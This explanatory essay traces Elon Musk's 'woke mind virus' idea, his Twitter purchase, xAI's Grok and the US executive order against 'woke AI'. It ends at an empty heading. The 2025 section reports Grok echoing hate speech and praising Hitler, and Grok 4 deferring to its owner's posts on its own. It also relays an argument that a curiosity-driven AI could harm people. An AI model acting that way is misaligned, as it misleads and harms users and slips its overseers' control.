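# Elon Musk's "woke mind virus" and the campaign against "woke AI"

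## What does Musk mean by the "woke mind virus", and did it lead him to buy Twitter?

Since December 2021, Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has called progressive culture a "woke mind virus", a contagious set of ideas that, in his view, could end civilisation. He has given it as a reason for buying the social network Twitter, now X, for $44 billion in October 2022, and for building an AI chatbot, Grok, in 2023. Other American conservatives took up the complaint about "woke AI", and in July 2025 it became the basis of a rule on what AI the US government may buy. Musk did not coin the phrase "woke mind virus", which joins two terms with separate histories, "woke" and "mind virus", and he has seldom defined it.

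### Where the phrase comes from

In African-American English, "woke" means awake, and "stay woke" was advice to watch for racial danger. The blues singer Lead Belly gave that advice at the end of a 1938 recording about the Scottsboro Boys, nine black youths whom two white women in Alabama had falsely accused of rape. Black Lives Matter activists popularized the phrase in 2014, after a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot Michael Brown. White progressives adopted it, and its meaning expanded beyond race to include sex and gender. By 2019 opponents were using it sarcastically for activism they thought showy or insincere, and by 2021 national Republicans were campaigning against "wokeness". The fact-checking site Snopes notes that Merriam-Webster now lists both senses of the word, one for alertness to injustice and one for liberal politics that the speaker finds unreasonable or extreme.

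The "virus" half of the phrase goes back to the biologist Richard Dawkins, whose essay *Viruses of the Mind* (Dawkins, 1991), published in 1993, compared religious faith to a computer virus. A virus needs a host that copies information accurately and follows the instructions in what it copies. Cells and computers do both. Human brains do both a little less reliably, though children's brains do so more than adults', and Dawkins therefore thought brains were vulnerable to ideas that are good at little except getting passed on. He listed symptoms as a medical textbook would: conviction without evidence, pride in that lack of evidence, and hostility to rival believers and to people who have left the faith. He added that sufferers probably won't know they are infected and may vigorously deny it.

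Musk first used the idea to describe the reaction to Covid. The fullest dated history is *When (and Why) Exactly Did Elon Musk Make His Hard Turn*, an extract from the 2026 book *Muskism* by the historian Slobodian and the technology writer Tarnoff. In early March 2020 Musk tweeted that the coronavirus panic was "dumb", and by the end of the month he was calling it a "mind virus". On 7 May he used the term on Joe Rogan's podcast. Rogan thought he meant malware in a brain implant, but Musk explained that he meant a "wrong-headed idea that goes viral". The political version probably came from the commentator Dave Rubin, who was tweeting about a "progressive mind virus" in 2019 and "Wokeism is a mind virus" by 2020. *Year of the Virus*, an article from February 2021, also applied a four-part test to "wokism" that was first developed for suicide cults and terrorist organisations, and concluded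 that it met all four conditions.

Ten months later Musk tweeted "traceroute woke_mind_virus". Traceroute is a command that lists the machines a message passes through on its way to a server. Musk told the conservative satire site The Babylon Bee that he wanted to know where the virus had started. The Daily Wire's *Musk Torches Wokeness* reports that in the same interview he called wokeness "arguably one of the biggest threats to modern civilization" and "divisive, exclusionary, and hateful". But most of his examples were about comedy, such as his complaint that *The Onion* and *Saturday Night Live* had stopped making fun of the left.

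Musk's claims about the virus escalated quickly in 2022. In April, according to a list of tweets that Snopes compiled, he blamed it for Netflix's financial troubles. On 18 May he called Yale University its epicentre, and a day later he said it would destroy civilisation and keep humanity from ever reaching Mars. On 12 December, six weeks after he took over Twitter, he wrote: "The woke mind virus is either defeated or nothing else matters." Fox Business' *Musk calls out 'activist employees' on Twitter* called this his strongest statement yet. He also used the phrase that month in a reply to Dawkins about an article in the journal *The American Naturalist*.

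### The claim at its strongest

Musk often uses "woke mind virus" as an all-purpose insult, on subjects as different as Netflix's finances and the end of civilisation, but he has also given parts of an argument behind it in several interviews. He told the television host Bill Maher in April 2023 that the virus is "anti-meritocratic" and that, as Fox News reported, "You can't question things. Even the questioning is bad." He told his authorised biographer, Walter Isaacson, that it was "fundamentally anti-science, anti-merit, and anti-human in general". He traced it to indoctrination at universities.

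Taken together, the remarks argue roughly that a technical civilisation depends on giving hard jobs to people who can do them and letting anybody point out a mistake. On this view, if institutions select people on other grounds and punish those who object, mistakes pile up because nobody dares to mention them. Universities spread the habit by training the next set of managers, teachers and journalists, and social media carries it to places it would not otherwise reach. It's easy to see why a man who wants to put a city on Mars would consider this a serious threat rather than a quarrel about manners.

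Musk doesn't explain why anyone would catch the virus. In *The Origins of Wokeness*, the programmer and investor Graham (2025) offers an explanation. He defines wokeness as an "aggressively performative focus on social justice", and he objects to the performance while granting that racism is a genuine problem. Graham argues that most people are unsure of the social rules. When zealots announce a new offence, other zealots adopt it to display their virtue, and then a much larger group goes along for fear of getting into trouble. Each success makes the rules change faster, which makes everyone more nervous and the next rule easier to impose. Organisations are even more susceptible because they copy one another's "best practices" and cannot safely wait and see. Graham relies mostly on memory and what he saw on campuses, so his account is plausible but not backed by measurement. It does explain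 how a norm could take over an institution in which few people believe in it.

### Does the metaphor work?

The virus comparison works only up to a point, because how an idea spreads doesn't settle whether it is true. True ideas, such as the germ theory of disease, spread too. Dawkins addressed this problem in a section of his essay headed "Is Science a Virus". He answered no, because useful programs spread when people evaluate and recommend them, while a virus spreads only because it carries the instruction to spread. So anyone who calls a belief a mind virus in his sense first has to show that people hold it without weighing it. "Woke" covers many beliefs, and calling them all a mind virus condemns them without examining each one. Some concern factual questions that researchers can test, such as whether employers treat identical applications differently by race. Others concern moral questions,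 such as whether a university should make up for past discrimination in whom it admits.

Musk has a better reply to this than his critics usually acknowledge. According to The Daily Wire (2023), he told Rogan in October 2023 that the virus needs the power to censor opposing views because it isn't strong enough to survive without it. Much like Dawkins, he gives a real criterion for being suspicious of an idea, which is that its holders punish questions. But this criterion identifies how people behave, and they can punish questions in defense of true beliefs as well as false ones.

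The virus metaphor can also be applied to Musk's own side. Slobodian and Tarnoff (2026), in *Elon Musk vs the woke mind virus*, write of an "anti-woke mind virus" that Musk set out to spread, and the journalist Higgins, in *The Making of an Anti-Woke Zealot*, describes him as catching a "MAGA mind-virus". These are jibes, but they are consistent with the metaphor. Graham, who ran an online forum for seven years, found that his users were about three times more likely to upvote something if it outraged them, which he attributes to social media in general and not to wokeness. Marks and Stanfill (2026), in *Don’t catch the woke mind virus*, studied the phrase on Twitter as one of six repeated slogans, among them "woke go broke" and "antiwhites deny white genocide", and found that the slogans had users and topics in common. This doesn't mean that everyone who says "woke mind virus" is a white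 nationalist, but it does suggest that people pass the phrase along much as Musk says others pass along wokeness.

If people infected with the "woke mind virus" typically deny it, then a progressive who disputes the diagnosis only confirms it, and no answer could count against it. The virus metaphor, taken seriously, therefore has the same fault Musk found in wokeness when he complained that "You can't question things".

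His evidence for the damage is also thin. As an example, he told Rogan that downtown San Francisco was a "zombie apocalypse" and blamed the city's philosophy. He gave no reason to blame that philosophy rather than housing costs or fentanyl, and he didn't compare San Francisco with other cities. Wokeness may also have been declining already when Musk declared that nothing else mattered. Graham, who sides with Musk on this, says that by every measure he has seen, it peaked in 2020 or 2021.

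### Why he bought Twitter

Musk may have acted on this theory even though it is weak, and his purchase of Twitter is the best available test of how far he did. He began buying shares in January 2022, a month after the traceroute tweet. By April he held 9.2% of the company, worth $2.9 billion, and its chief executive, Parag Agrawal, had offered him a seat on the board. Musk decided that a seat was not enough, and on 13 April he sent a proposal to buy the company at $54.20 a share, which he recorded in a securities filing (Musk, 2022, *Schedule 13D*). In the letter, he gave free speech as his reason, calling it "a societal imperative for a functioning democracy" (Smith, 2022, *Musk Beelines for Outright Twitter Buy With 54% Premium Bid*).

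According to a London Review of Books review of two books on the affair, Musk then declined to look at the company's private accounts before signing, and his lawyers drafted a contract so generous to the seller that Twitter's side could hardly believe it. Within weeks he put the deal "temporarily on hold", saying he doubted Twitter's count of real users. On 8 July he filed to terminate it, and Twitter sued to enforce the contract. His lawyers told him he would lose, and he closed at the original price in October.

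A year later, Musk told Joe Rogan that he had bought Twitter because it was having "a corrosive effect on civilization". He said it had given a philosophy that would otherwise have stayed in San Francisco "an information technology weapon" to spread a mind virus to the rest of the Earth.

Musk probably didn't invent this motive afterwards to justify an expensive mistake, since he was calling wokeness a threat to civilisation before he bought his first share. Jones (2023), in *Elon Musk bought Twitter to save it from ‘falling off a cliff’*, reports from Isaacson's biography that in the spring of 2022 he was already blaming the "woke mind virus" for the state of free speech in America. His attempt to withdraw from the deal is weaker evidence against this motive than it seems, because he told Isaacson at the time that he still meant to buy the company, but at about half the price.

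Isaacson's reporting shows that Musk also had other motives for buying Twitter. He had about $10 billion in cash from selling shares, his other businesses were going well, and calm unsettles him. Isaacson calls Twitter his "addictive playground" and says that owning it would make him "king of the school yard". Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s ‘Manic’ Mood Swings Captured in Stunning Excerpt from Upcoming Book* prints the passages on X.com, Musk's long-standing idea for a social network that also handles payments. On 9 April, the day he settled on buying Twitter, he told Isaacson that he needed its users as a "booster" for X.com. Earlier that day he had been texting his brother about starting a new network from scratch, which suggests that ridding Twitter of the virus was not his most urgent aim. In a message sent at 3:30 one morning, he was excited about finally building X.com and mentioned a civic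 purpose second, "hopefully, helping democracy and civil discourse while doing so". Isaacson also points to a family matter, as Musk blamed the virus for his break with his transgender daughter. Her own public statement, quoted in *Review of Walter Isaacson’s Elon Musk*, was a court petition saying that she no longer wished to be related to him "in any way, shape or form".

Slobodian and Tarnoff also point to material grievances. Musk disliked President Biden's proposed wealth tax, his administration's support for unions and its tougher regulators, and was enraged when the White House left him out of a meeting of electric-car makers in August 2021. They also list a Justice Department suit against SpaceX, but that came in August 2023, after he bought Twitter in 2022. The other grievances help to explain why he turned to the right, but they explain the purchase only if he wanted Twitter in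 order to change who governed. The evidence for that is one remark, which Isaacson took for a joke: when Musk's teenage sons asked him why he was buying Twitter, he said, "How else are we going to get Trump elected in 2024?"

So concern about the virus probably explains why Musk thought Twitter was worth fixing. The spare cash and the manic mood that Isaacson describes better explain why he moved to buy it that April, in that way and at that price. By his own account, he wasn't motivated by the value of Twitter's posts as training data for AI, which he later called a "side benefit" he noticed only after the purchase.

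Once in charge, he cut more than three-quarters of the staff, restored banned accounts, including Donald Trump's and those of white supremacists, and sold the blue ticks that had marked verified public figures to anyone who would pay $8 a month. He gave selected journalists internal documents on past moderation, known as the "Twitter Files". He had said he would count it a success if both left and right felt uncomfortable on the site. Graham thinks he neutralised Twitter's wokeness "without censoring either" side. CJR's *Elon Musk wants to blame someone else for Twitter’s decline* (2023) judged that most of the changes seemed to favour the right, and Slobodian and Tarnoff report that Musk had engineers boost his posts so that they reached people who didn't follow him. Both accounts can be accurate, because a site can promote one side's posts without removing the other's.

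### The "Muskism" reading

Slobodian and Tarnoff don't think that money, lockdowns or hurt pride can account for the apocalyptic tone. Musk has long held that humans must merge with machines to keep pace with AI, and he saw social media as an early form of that merger, with millions of minds on one network. On their account, an infection in that network would threaten the whole project. They also argue that technology that breaks down the boundary between the natural and the artificial can weaken other boundaries. For example, trans people use medicine to change their bodies, and protesters use phones to film the police. On their reading, Musk wants humans to merge with machines but remain "segmented by gender, race, and class". They call this "cyborg conservatism", and take "woke" to be his word for anything that threatens it.

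A defender would say that Musk's stated objections, to unfair selection and the silencing of dissent, are explanation enough, and that plenty of people share them without wanting to merge with a computer. He told Maher that he was a moderate and pointed to his career in sustainable energy. The first half of the *Muskism* reading nonetheless fits his own words well, since "traceroute" and "information technology weapon" suggest that he thinks of a culture as a network. The second half is inference. "Pronouns suck", the July 2020 tweet that Slobodian and Tarnoff treat as the start of his campaign against trans people, doesn't mention machines. Their stronger evidence is that, by their count, he used the platform to promote right-wing movements and governments in at least 16 countries between 2023 and 2025. A concern for merit and open debate doesn't obviously require that.

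## How did Musk build the idea into xAI and Grok?

Musk applied the theory to AI within two months of taking over Twitter. OpenAI, which he had co-founded in 2015 and left in 2018, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He at first called it "scary good", but on 16 December he replied to a tweet by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "The danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly." By February he was talking to researchers about a laboratory to rival OpenAI, Prakash reported in *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the ‘woke’ A.I. company* (2023). One of them, Igor Babuschkin, said the aim was to improve the models' reasoning and "factualness". Musk tweeted a meme in which "BasedAI" swept away "Woke AI" ("based" is online slang, popular on the right, for unafraid of controversy).

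Musk registered a company, X.AI Corp, in Nevada before telling Fox News host Tucker Carlson in April 2023 that he would build "TruthGPT". The Associated Press's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023) quotes him promising a "maximum truth-seeking AI". He launched the company as xAI in July, and it released the chatbot in November as Grok, a word from a Robert Heinlein novel. xAI is now part of SpaceX.

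### Why a "woke" AI would be deadly

Musk has given his argument in pieces, which fit together roughly like this:

1. Training an AI to be woke means training it to say things it does not hold true.
2. An AI that has learned to lie is dangerous, and more so as it becomes more powerful.
3. The safe AI is therefore one that seeks truth above all else.

Musk gave most of the detail at a public audio event two days after the launch, which Hawley describes in *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries*. He said xAI had to let its AI "say what it really believes is true", even if that offended people. To illustrate the danger of doing otherwise, he cited HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which goes wrong when its makers tell it to lie. He thought an AI that wanted to understand the universe would keep humans around because they are more interesting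 than lifeless planets and moons. He also thought that building an AI to seek truth avoided the awkward question of whose morality to program into it.

Musk has since given a more lurid version. According to AM 920 The Answer's *Musk issues woke AI warning*, he said other AIs had rated misgendering someone as worse than global thermonuclear war. He said a very powerful AI with that ranking might conclude that the only certain way to prevent misgendering was to kill everybody.

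### Is woke training really lying?

Equating "woke" answers with lies confuses honesty, accuracy and agreement with Musk. An AI is honest if it says what it believes, and accurate if what it says is true. A chatbot that learned from left-leaning text that rent control works, and says so, may be wrong but isn't lying. The HAL example is about dishonesty, while most of the answers Musk complains about are at worst inaccurate. *Elon Musk Is Bringing the Culture Wars to AI* (Perrigo, 2023) makes the related objection that language models do assert falsehoods, but that this problem is largely separate from companies' efforts to make them less racist and sexist.

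Musk can reasonably reply that if the people who grade a model's answers prefer comfortable answers to correct ones, the model learns to give comfortable answers, and may carry the habit into subjects unrelated to politics. Political training can therefore teach something like lying. But this is equally true of training that steers a model away from woke answers. By Musk's own argument, Grok is safe only if xAI changes its answers because they are false, not because he dislikes them.

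Many of the disputed answers aren't factual claims. In February 2023 Musk called it "concerning" that ChatGPT would not produce a racial slur even in an imaginary scenario. A refusal can be silly or harmful but not false. The misgendering example is also about values, because facts alone can't settle how bad each thing is. Musk could answer that a crazy ranking of values is as dangerous as a false belief, and that a chatbot which presents one side's morality as settled fact misleads its users. Both points seem right, but they are reasons to care which values an AI has, and an instruction to seek truth doesn't give it values.

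The blogger Scott Alexander raised a different problem with the third step within days of the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He pointed out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies usually ends badly for the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or it could learn all it wanted about happy humans and move on to other subjects. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly objects that keeping people happy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths.

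Alexander also doubted that anyone could build such an AI on purpose. Developers reward behaviour that looks curious, and many different goals produce the same behaviour in training. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system would pass every test of curiosity. Once it was powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because empty space is easy to know completely. He thought it safer to build an AI that follows orders, since its owner can still tell it to stop.

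Musk had presented the plan only as the best he could come up with, and Alexander agreed that writing one culture's morality into an AI "feels creepy" and could end moral progress. A defender of Musk could also drop the third step and keep the other two, holding that honesty is necessary for a safe AI but not sufficient. That position is much easier to defend, but it requires someone at xAI to choose Grok's other values, which is the decision Musk hoped to avoid.

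xAI also had only two or three people on its safety team for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens, according to two people familiar with the company who spoke to The Washington Post for *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*.

### Where a chatbot's politics come from

A company can shape a chatbot's politics in at least four places. The first is the training text. A large language model (LLM), the system that produces a chatbot's replies, learns by predicting enormous amounts of writing and picks up the views that are common there. Developers choose the text and decide how much weight each part gets. For example, Snoswell writes in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* that OpenAI showed GPT-3, one of its early models, Wikipedia up to six times more than other sources. Changing the training text means training the model again, which is slow and expensive.

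The next step is fine-tuning, in which people or other models rate and correct the model's answers. The company then writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. An engineer can change the system prompt in minutes, but one new sentence can have unintended effects. A chatbot such as Grok can also search the web and X while it writes an answer, and what it finds affects the answer. Companies can also add filters that block some requests or replies.

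Internal documents that the journalist Grace Kay obtained for Business Insider in February 2025 give the best view of xAI's fine-tuning. xAI employed human "tutors" to grade Grok's answers and told them to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". One worker told Kay that they seemed to be training "the Maga version of ChatGPT". According to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, xAI also had the tutors challenge Grok's answers on feminism and socialism.

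Some of the guidance is more careful than that remark suggests. Snoswell reports that Grok was not to "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", and that it should not pretend both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. According to the extract from Slobodian and Tarnoff's book, Grok should not bring up systemic racism "without providing evidence or considering alternative perspectives". This is good advice about any contested claim, but here it appears in a list of specifically woke errors, so it is applied to only one side. The extract also says that if a user asks whether people can be racist towards whites, the answer should be a "hard yes". That is correct in the everyday sense of "racist", but some academics define racism as prejudice backed by social power, and on their definition the answer could be no. The rule therefore treats a disagreement about the word's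 meaning as a factual question with one right answer.

### The episodes of 2025

The system prompt caused most of Grok's public embarrassments. In February 2025 users discovered a new instruction that kept Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee, as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). The company removed the instruction and said the employee had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

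On 14 May Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, regardless of what they had asked. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* mentions one such reply to a question about a baseball player's salary. The idea that white South Africans face a genocide is a conspiracy theory, and Musk, who grew up there, often posts similar claims. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but it never said who. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, require review of any change to them, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts was a real concession, and outsiders used them to work out what happened next.

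In June a user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been "more frequent and deadly", according to ZME Science. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* notes that several studies support the claim about deaths. It also describes how New York Times reporters ran Grok with xAI's old system prompts and asked each version the same questions. With the May prompt, Grok declined to answer the violence question "without neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, which told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, it answered that the data associated the left with more violent incidents.

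That July prompt also told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, though it said politically incorrect claims should be "well substantiated". Fortune (2025) reported that when a user asked about electing more Democrats, Grok said it would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", after a robotic Hitler in an old video game. xAI apologised for "horrific behavior" and said an update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

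The programmer Willison (2025) reprinted xAI's account of how it found the cause. Engineers removed instructions and reran the system to see which ones mattered, and identified three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. xAI said these instructions led Grok to put engaging the user above its core values and to echo any hate speech already in the thread. Snoswell had instead blamed the published lines about media bias and political incorrectness. xAI's version is probably closer to the truth, because the company could run the tests and its account fits Musk's remark about compliance. But it doesn't make the episode a pure accident, because one of the three lines was the anti-woke instruction, and xAI had combined it with an order to imitate whichever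 user it was answering, on a site where Musk had restored the accounts of white supremacists.

At the xAI launch, Musk warned that an AI trained to be good could easily flip into the opposite. Alexander replied that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism and that he had never seen it flip. But Grok, which xAI had told not to worry about political correctness, later praised Hitler.

Grok 4, which Musk unveiled the day after those posts, had a problem in the fourth layer. Willison, in *Grok* (2025), asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before replying. *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reports the news agency AFP's finding that it also consulted Musk's views on whether to colonise Mars. It had no official instruction to do this. xAI said the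 model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. The company then added a line to the prompt telling Grok to give its own "reasoned perspective". xAI's explanation is plausible, and if it is right, a chatbot can defer to its owner without anyone asking it to.

### Removing bias or correcting dissent?

Musk defends these changes by arguing that an untouched model isn't neutral. In a July 2025 post reproduced by Maginative, he wrote that the internet holds a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense and a much smaller one from the right, because "The right doesn't write very much!" He blamed "garbage" in the training text for Grok's failures and promised to select the text more carefully. By this reasoning, pushing the model away from the text's political lean corrects it. He can also point out that other companies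 adjust their models, and AI ethicists told Axios much the same for *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025). One of them, Rumman Chowdhury, whom Musk had dismissed from Twitter, said that he merely says "the quiet part out loud".

Slobodian and Tarnoff reject the premise. They argue that a language model can't be a truth-seeking device because it only reproduces statistical patterns in its training text, and that the Hitler posts show the internet also holds plenty of far-right material. The first claim goes too far, since developers can and do train models to make fewer factual errors. The second is fair, but it doesn't refute Musk, who said only that there was more left-wing material.

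The changes are better judged by whether they corrected errors. The February instruction clearly didn't, since it shielded two named men from criticism. The change on political violence replaced an answer that had research behind it, at least on deaths. In another case, a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and WBUR (2025) reports that the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his own causes. Neither answer is an error in any ordinary sense. Critics said an owner was correcting answers he disliked, and that reading fits the cases that became public better than xAI's does. Musk's argument about the training text may still be sound, but it doesn't explain these changes.

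Musk also had less control over Grok than critics sometimes imply. In the New York Times tests, the July changes moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right but moved about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. Platformer notes that Grok often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues.

### Grokipedia and Grok in late 2026

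In late 2025 Musk extended the project to reference works with Grokipedia, an AI-written alternative to Wikipedia. Slobodian and Tarnoff object that it presents his opinions as facts, citing its discussion of the "empirical underpinnings" of "white genocide theory". Landymore (2026), in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*, adds that Grokipedia has cited neo-Nazi forums as sources. Musk plans to etch the text onto metal and send it into space. Grokipedia might have a more practical effect on what future chatbots learn, because developers have given Wikipedia extra weight in training text in the past and could do the same with Grokipedia.

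Grok still doesn't reliably take Musk's side. On 8 November 2026 he asked it to check a meme about "white guilt" that Landymore described as playing down the Atlantic slave trade. Grok called the meme "mostly accurate". Another user then asked whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account. Grok said yes, quoted the account's posts praising Hitler and Nazism, and added that Musk had replied to and retweeted the account several times before.

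Grok has struggled to keep up as a business. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Musk told staff at Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that xAI had "fallen behind". In October he confirmed that Grok Bot would also run on rival companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. Qué!'s *Elon Musk dobla el brazo y Grok Claude entra en Grok Bot* (2026) points out that he had called Claude evil six months earlier. His 2022 tweet made no exception for AI used as a tool, though he may think a rival's model is harmless in that role and dangerous only as a superintelligence.

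## How did "woke AI" become a target of US federal policy?

The complaint reached a much wider audience in February 2024, after Google added a new image generator to its Gemini chatbot. Users who asked for Vikings, popes or America's Founding Fathers got pictures of black, Asian and female ones. The chatbot also drew non-white soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. Within weeks, Google stopped Gemini from making images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

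Musk called this "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming". The pictures probably helped his cause more than his warnings about AI that lies, because anyone could see the mistake without an opinion on how to train AI.

### From Gemini to the White House

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had worked with Musk at PayPal, was among those who took up the Gemini episode. He became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. He and another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, designed the order on woke AI, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Sacks publicly credited Christopher Rufo, an activist known for his campaign against critical race theory, with helping to define "woke".

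Republicans in Congress were pursuing a related complaint. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor their AI products. The involvement of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, is better documented after the order than before it. In January 2026 the institute's *An America First Federal AI Framework* urged Congress to set national standards for AI "without politically biased outputs".

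Musk's influence on the order is harder to determine. He left his government post at the end of May 2025 and fell out with Trump publicly a week later, so he was poorly placed to dictate the order Trump signed on 23 July. But both of its designers knew him, and Krishnan had helped him at Twitter just after he took over the company. "Truth-seeking", the name of one of the order's two requirements, had been Musk's slogan for Grok since 2023.

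Musk had also popularised one of the order's three examples, a model's answer that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. In early 2024 users asked Gemini this question about Caitlyn Jenner, the transgender former Olympic champion, and Musk repeated the answer in posts and interviews. He didn't invent the test, and it circulated so widely among conservatives that Sacks could have found it without him. Sacks and Krishnan made the policy, but Musk probably supplied much of the language and the audience for it.

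### What the executive order requires

Trump signed Executive Order 14319 at an event co-hosted by Sacks's podcast, *All-In*. He told the audience that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). The order itself, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, is more restrained and uses "woke" only in its title. Its named target is "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), the usual term for efforts to include under-represented groups.

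The drafters use DEI to cover four things in an AI model:

- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex
- manipulating how the model's outputs represent race or sex
- incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism
- discriminating by race or sex

Few people would defend a model that distorts facts, but a model that "incorporates" the concept of unconscious bias may only be explaining what psychologists have argued about it. The drafters put this list in the order's statement of purpose, not its legal definitions, so it is better evidence of their concerns than of vendors' obligations.

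Besides the nuclear example, they cite the Gemini pictures and a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. Only the Gemini pictures were factual errors, so a rule about truthfulness would not cover the other two.

Under the order, agencies may buy only LLMs developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

1. Truth-seeking. A model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. It must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
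2. Ideological neutrality. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The exception in the neutrality principle is large. Trump told the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing their ideological judgements, for example in a system prompt or test results. Taken literally, this would let a company sell the government a chatbot with partisan instructions, as long as the company published them and the chatbot got its facts right. An agency could still decide not to buy it.

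The order covers only what the federal government buys. Companies may sell any model to everyone else, and the order says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI in the private market. It also allows exceptions for national security systems. A vendor that breaks the terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the agency then ends the contract, the vendor must pay the cost of taking the system out of service. The order gives outsiders no right to sue.

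### From the order to the contract

Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, turned the principles into instructions for agencies in memo M-26-04 on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) restated both principles but left out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must collect documents, but the memo set no pass mark for neutrality. Most large developers already publish much of the required minimum: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles.

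An agency that wants more assurance, for instance about a chatbot that the public will use, can ask for "enhanced" disclosure, which can include the system prompt, the content filters, any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government, and the results of bias tests. In one such test, the vendor compares the model's answers to paired prompts on political topics. The memo exempts national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply it there where practicable. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

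The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, had more trouble writing the principles into a contract. It published a first draft of its clause in March 2026 (GSA, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). A second draft in June loosened most of the clause but tightened the part about bias (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The version that took effect on 19 October cut that part back sharply (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026).

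| | March draft | June draft | October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | "commercial efforts" to follow both principles | must "ensure" that the model follows them | "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Ideology | bans favouring "ideological dogmas", with DEI as the example | keeps the ban but drops the example | drops the ban on building in partisan judgements |
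| Government tests | at any time, using benchmarks it need not disclose | at any time, with disclosure only if it acts against the vendor over bias | still include "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Decommissioning costs | no cap | cap set by the contracting officer | at most 25% of the affected order |

The October version is a "class deviation", a policy that GSA can use at once while it prepares a formal rule. The phrase "unbiased AI principles" now appears only in a requirement that vendors hand over documents and testing methods on request. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded to its removal elsewhere with "Hallelujah". *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that she thought the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". GSA couldn't drop the principles entirely because the executive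 order still binds it.

The Pentagon took the opposite approach a day later. In a memo of 20 October, its contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, told military buyers that they must comply with the order and gave them model contract language that names the principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, notes that buyers may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. So the same vendor can now face a general duty of accuracy in a GSA contract and an explicit neutrality requirement in a military one.

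### Can a vendor promise neutrality?

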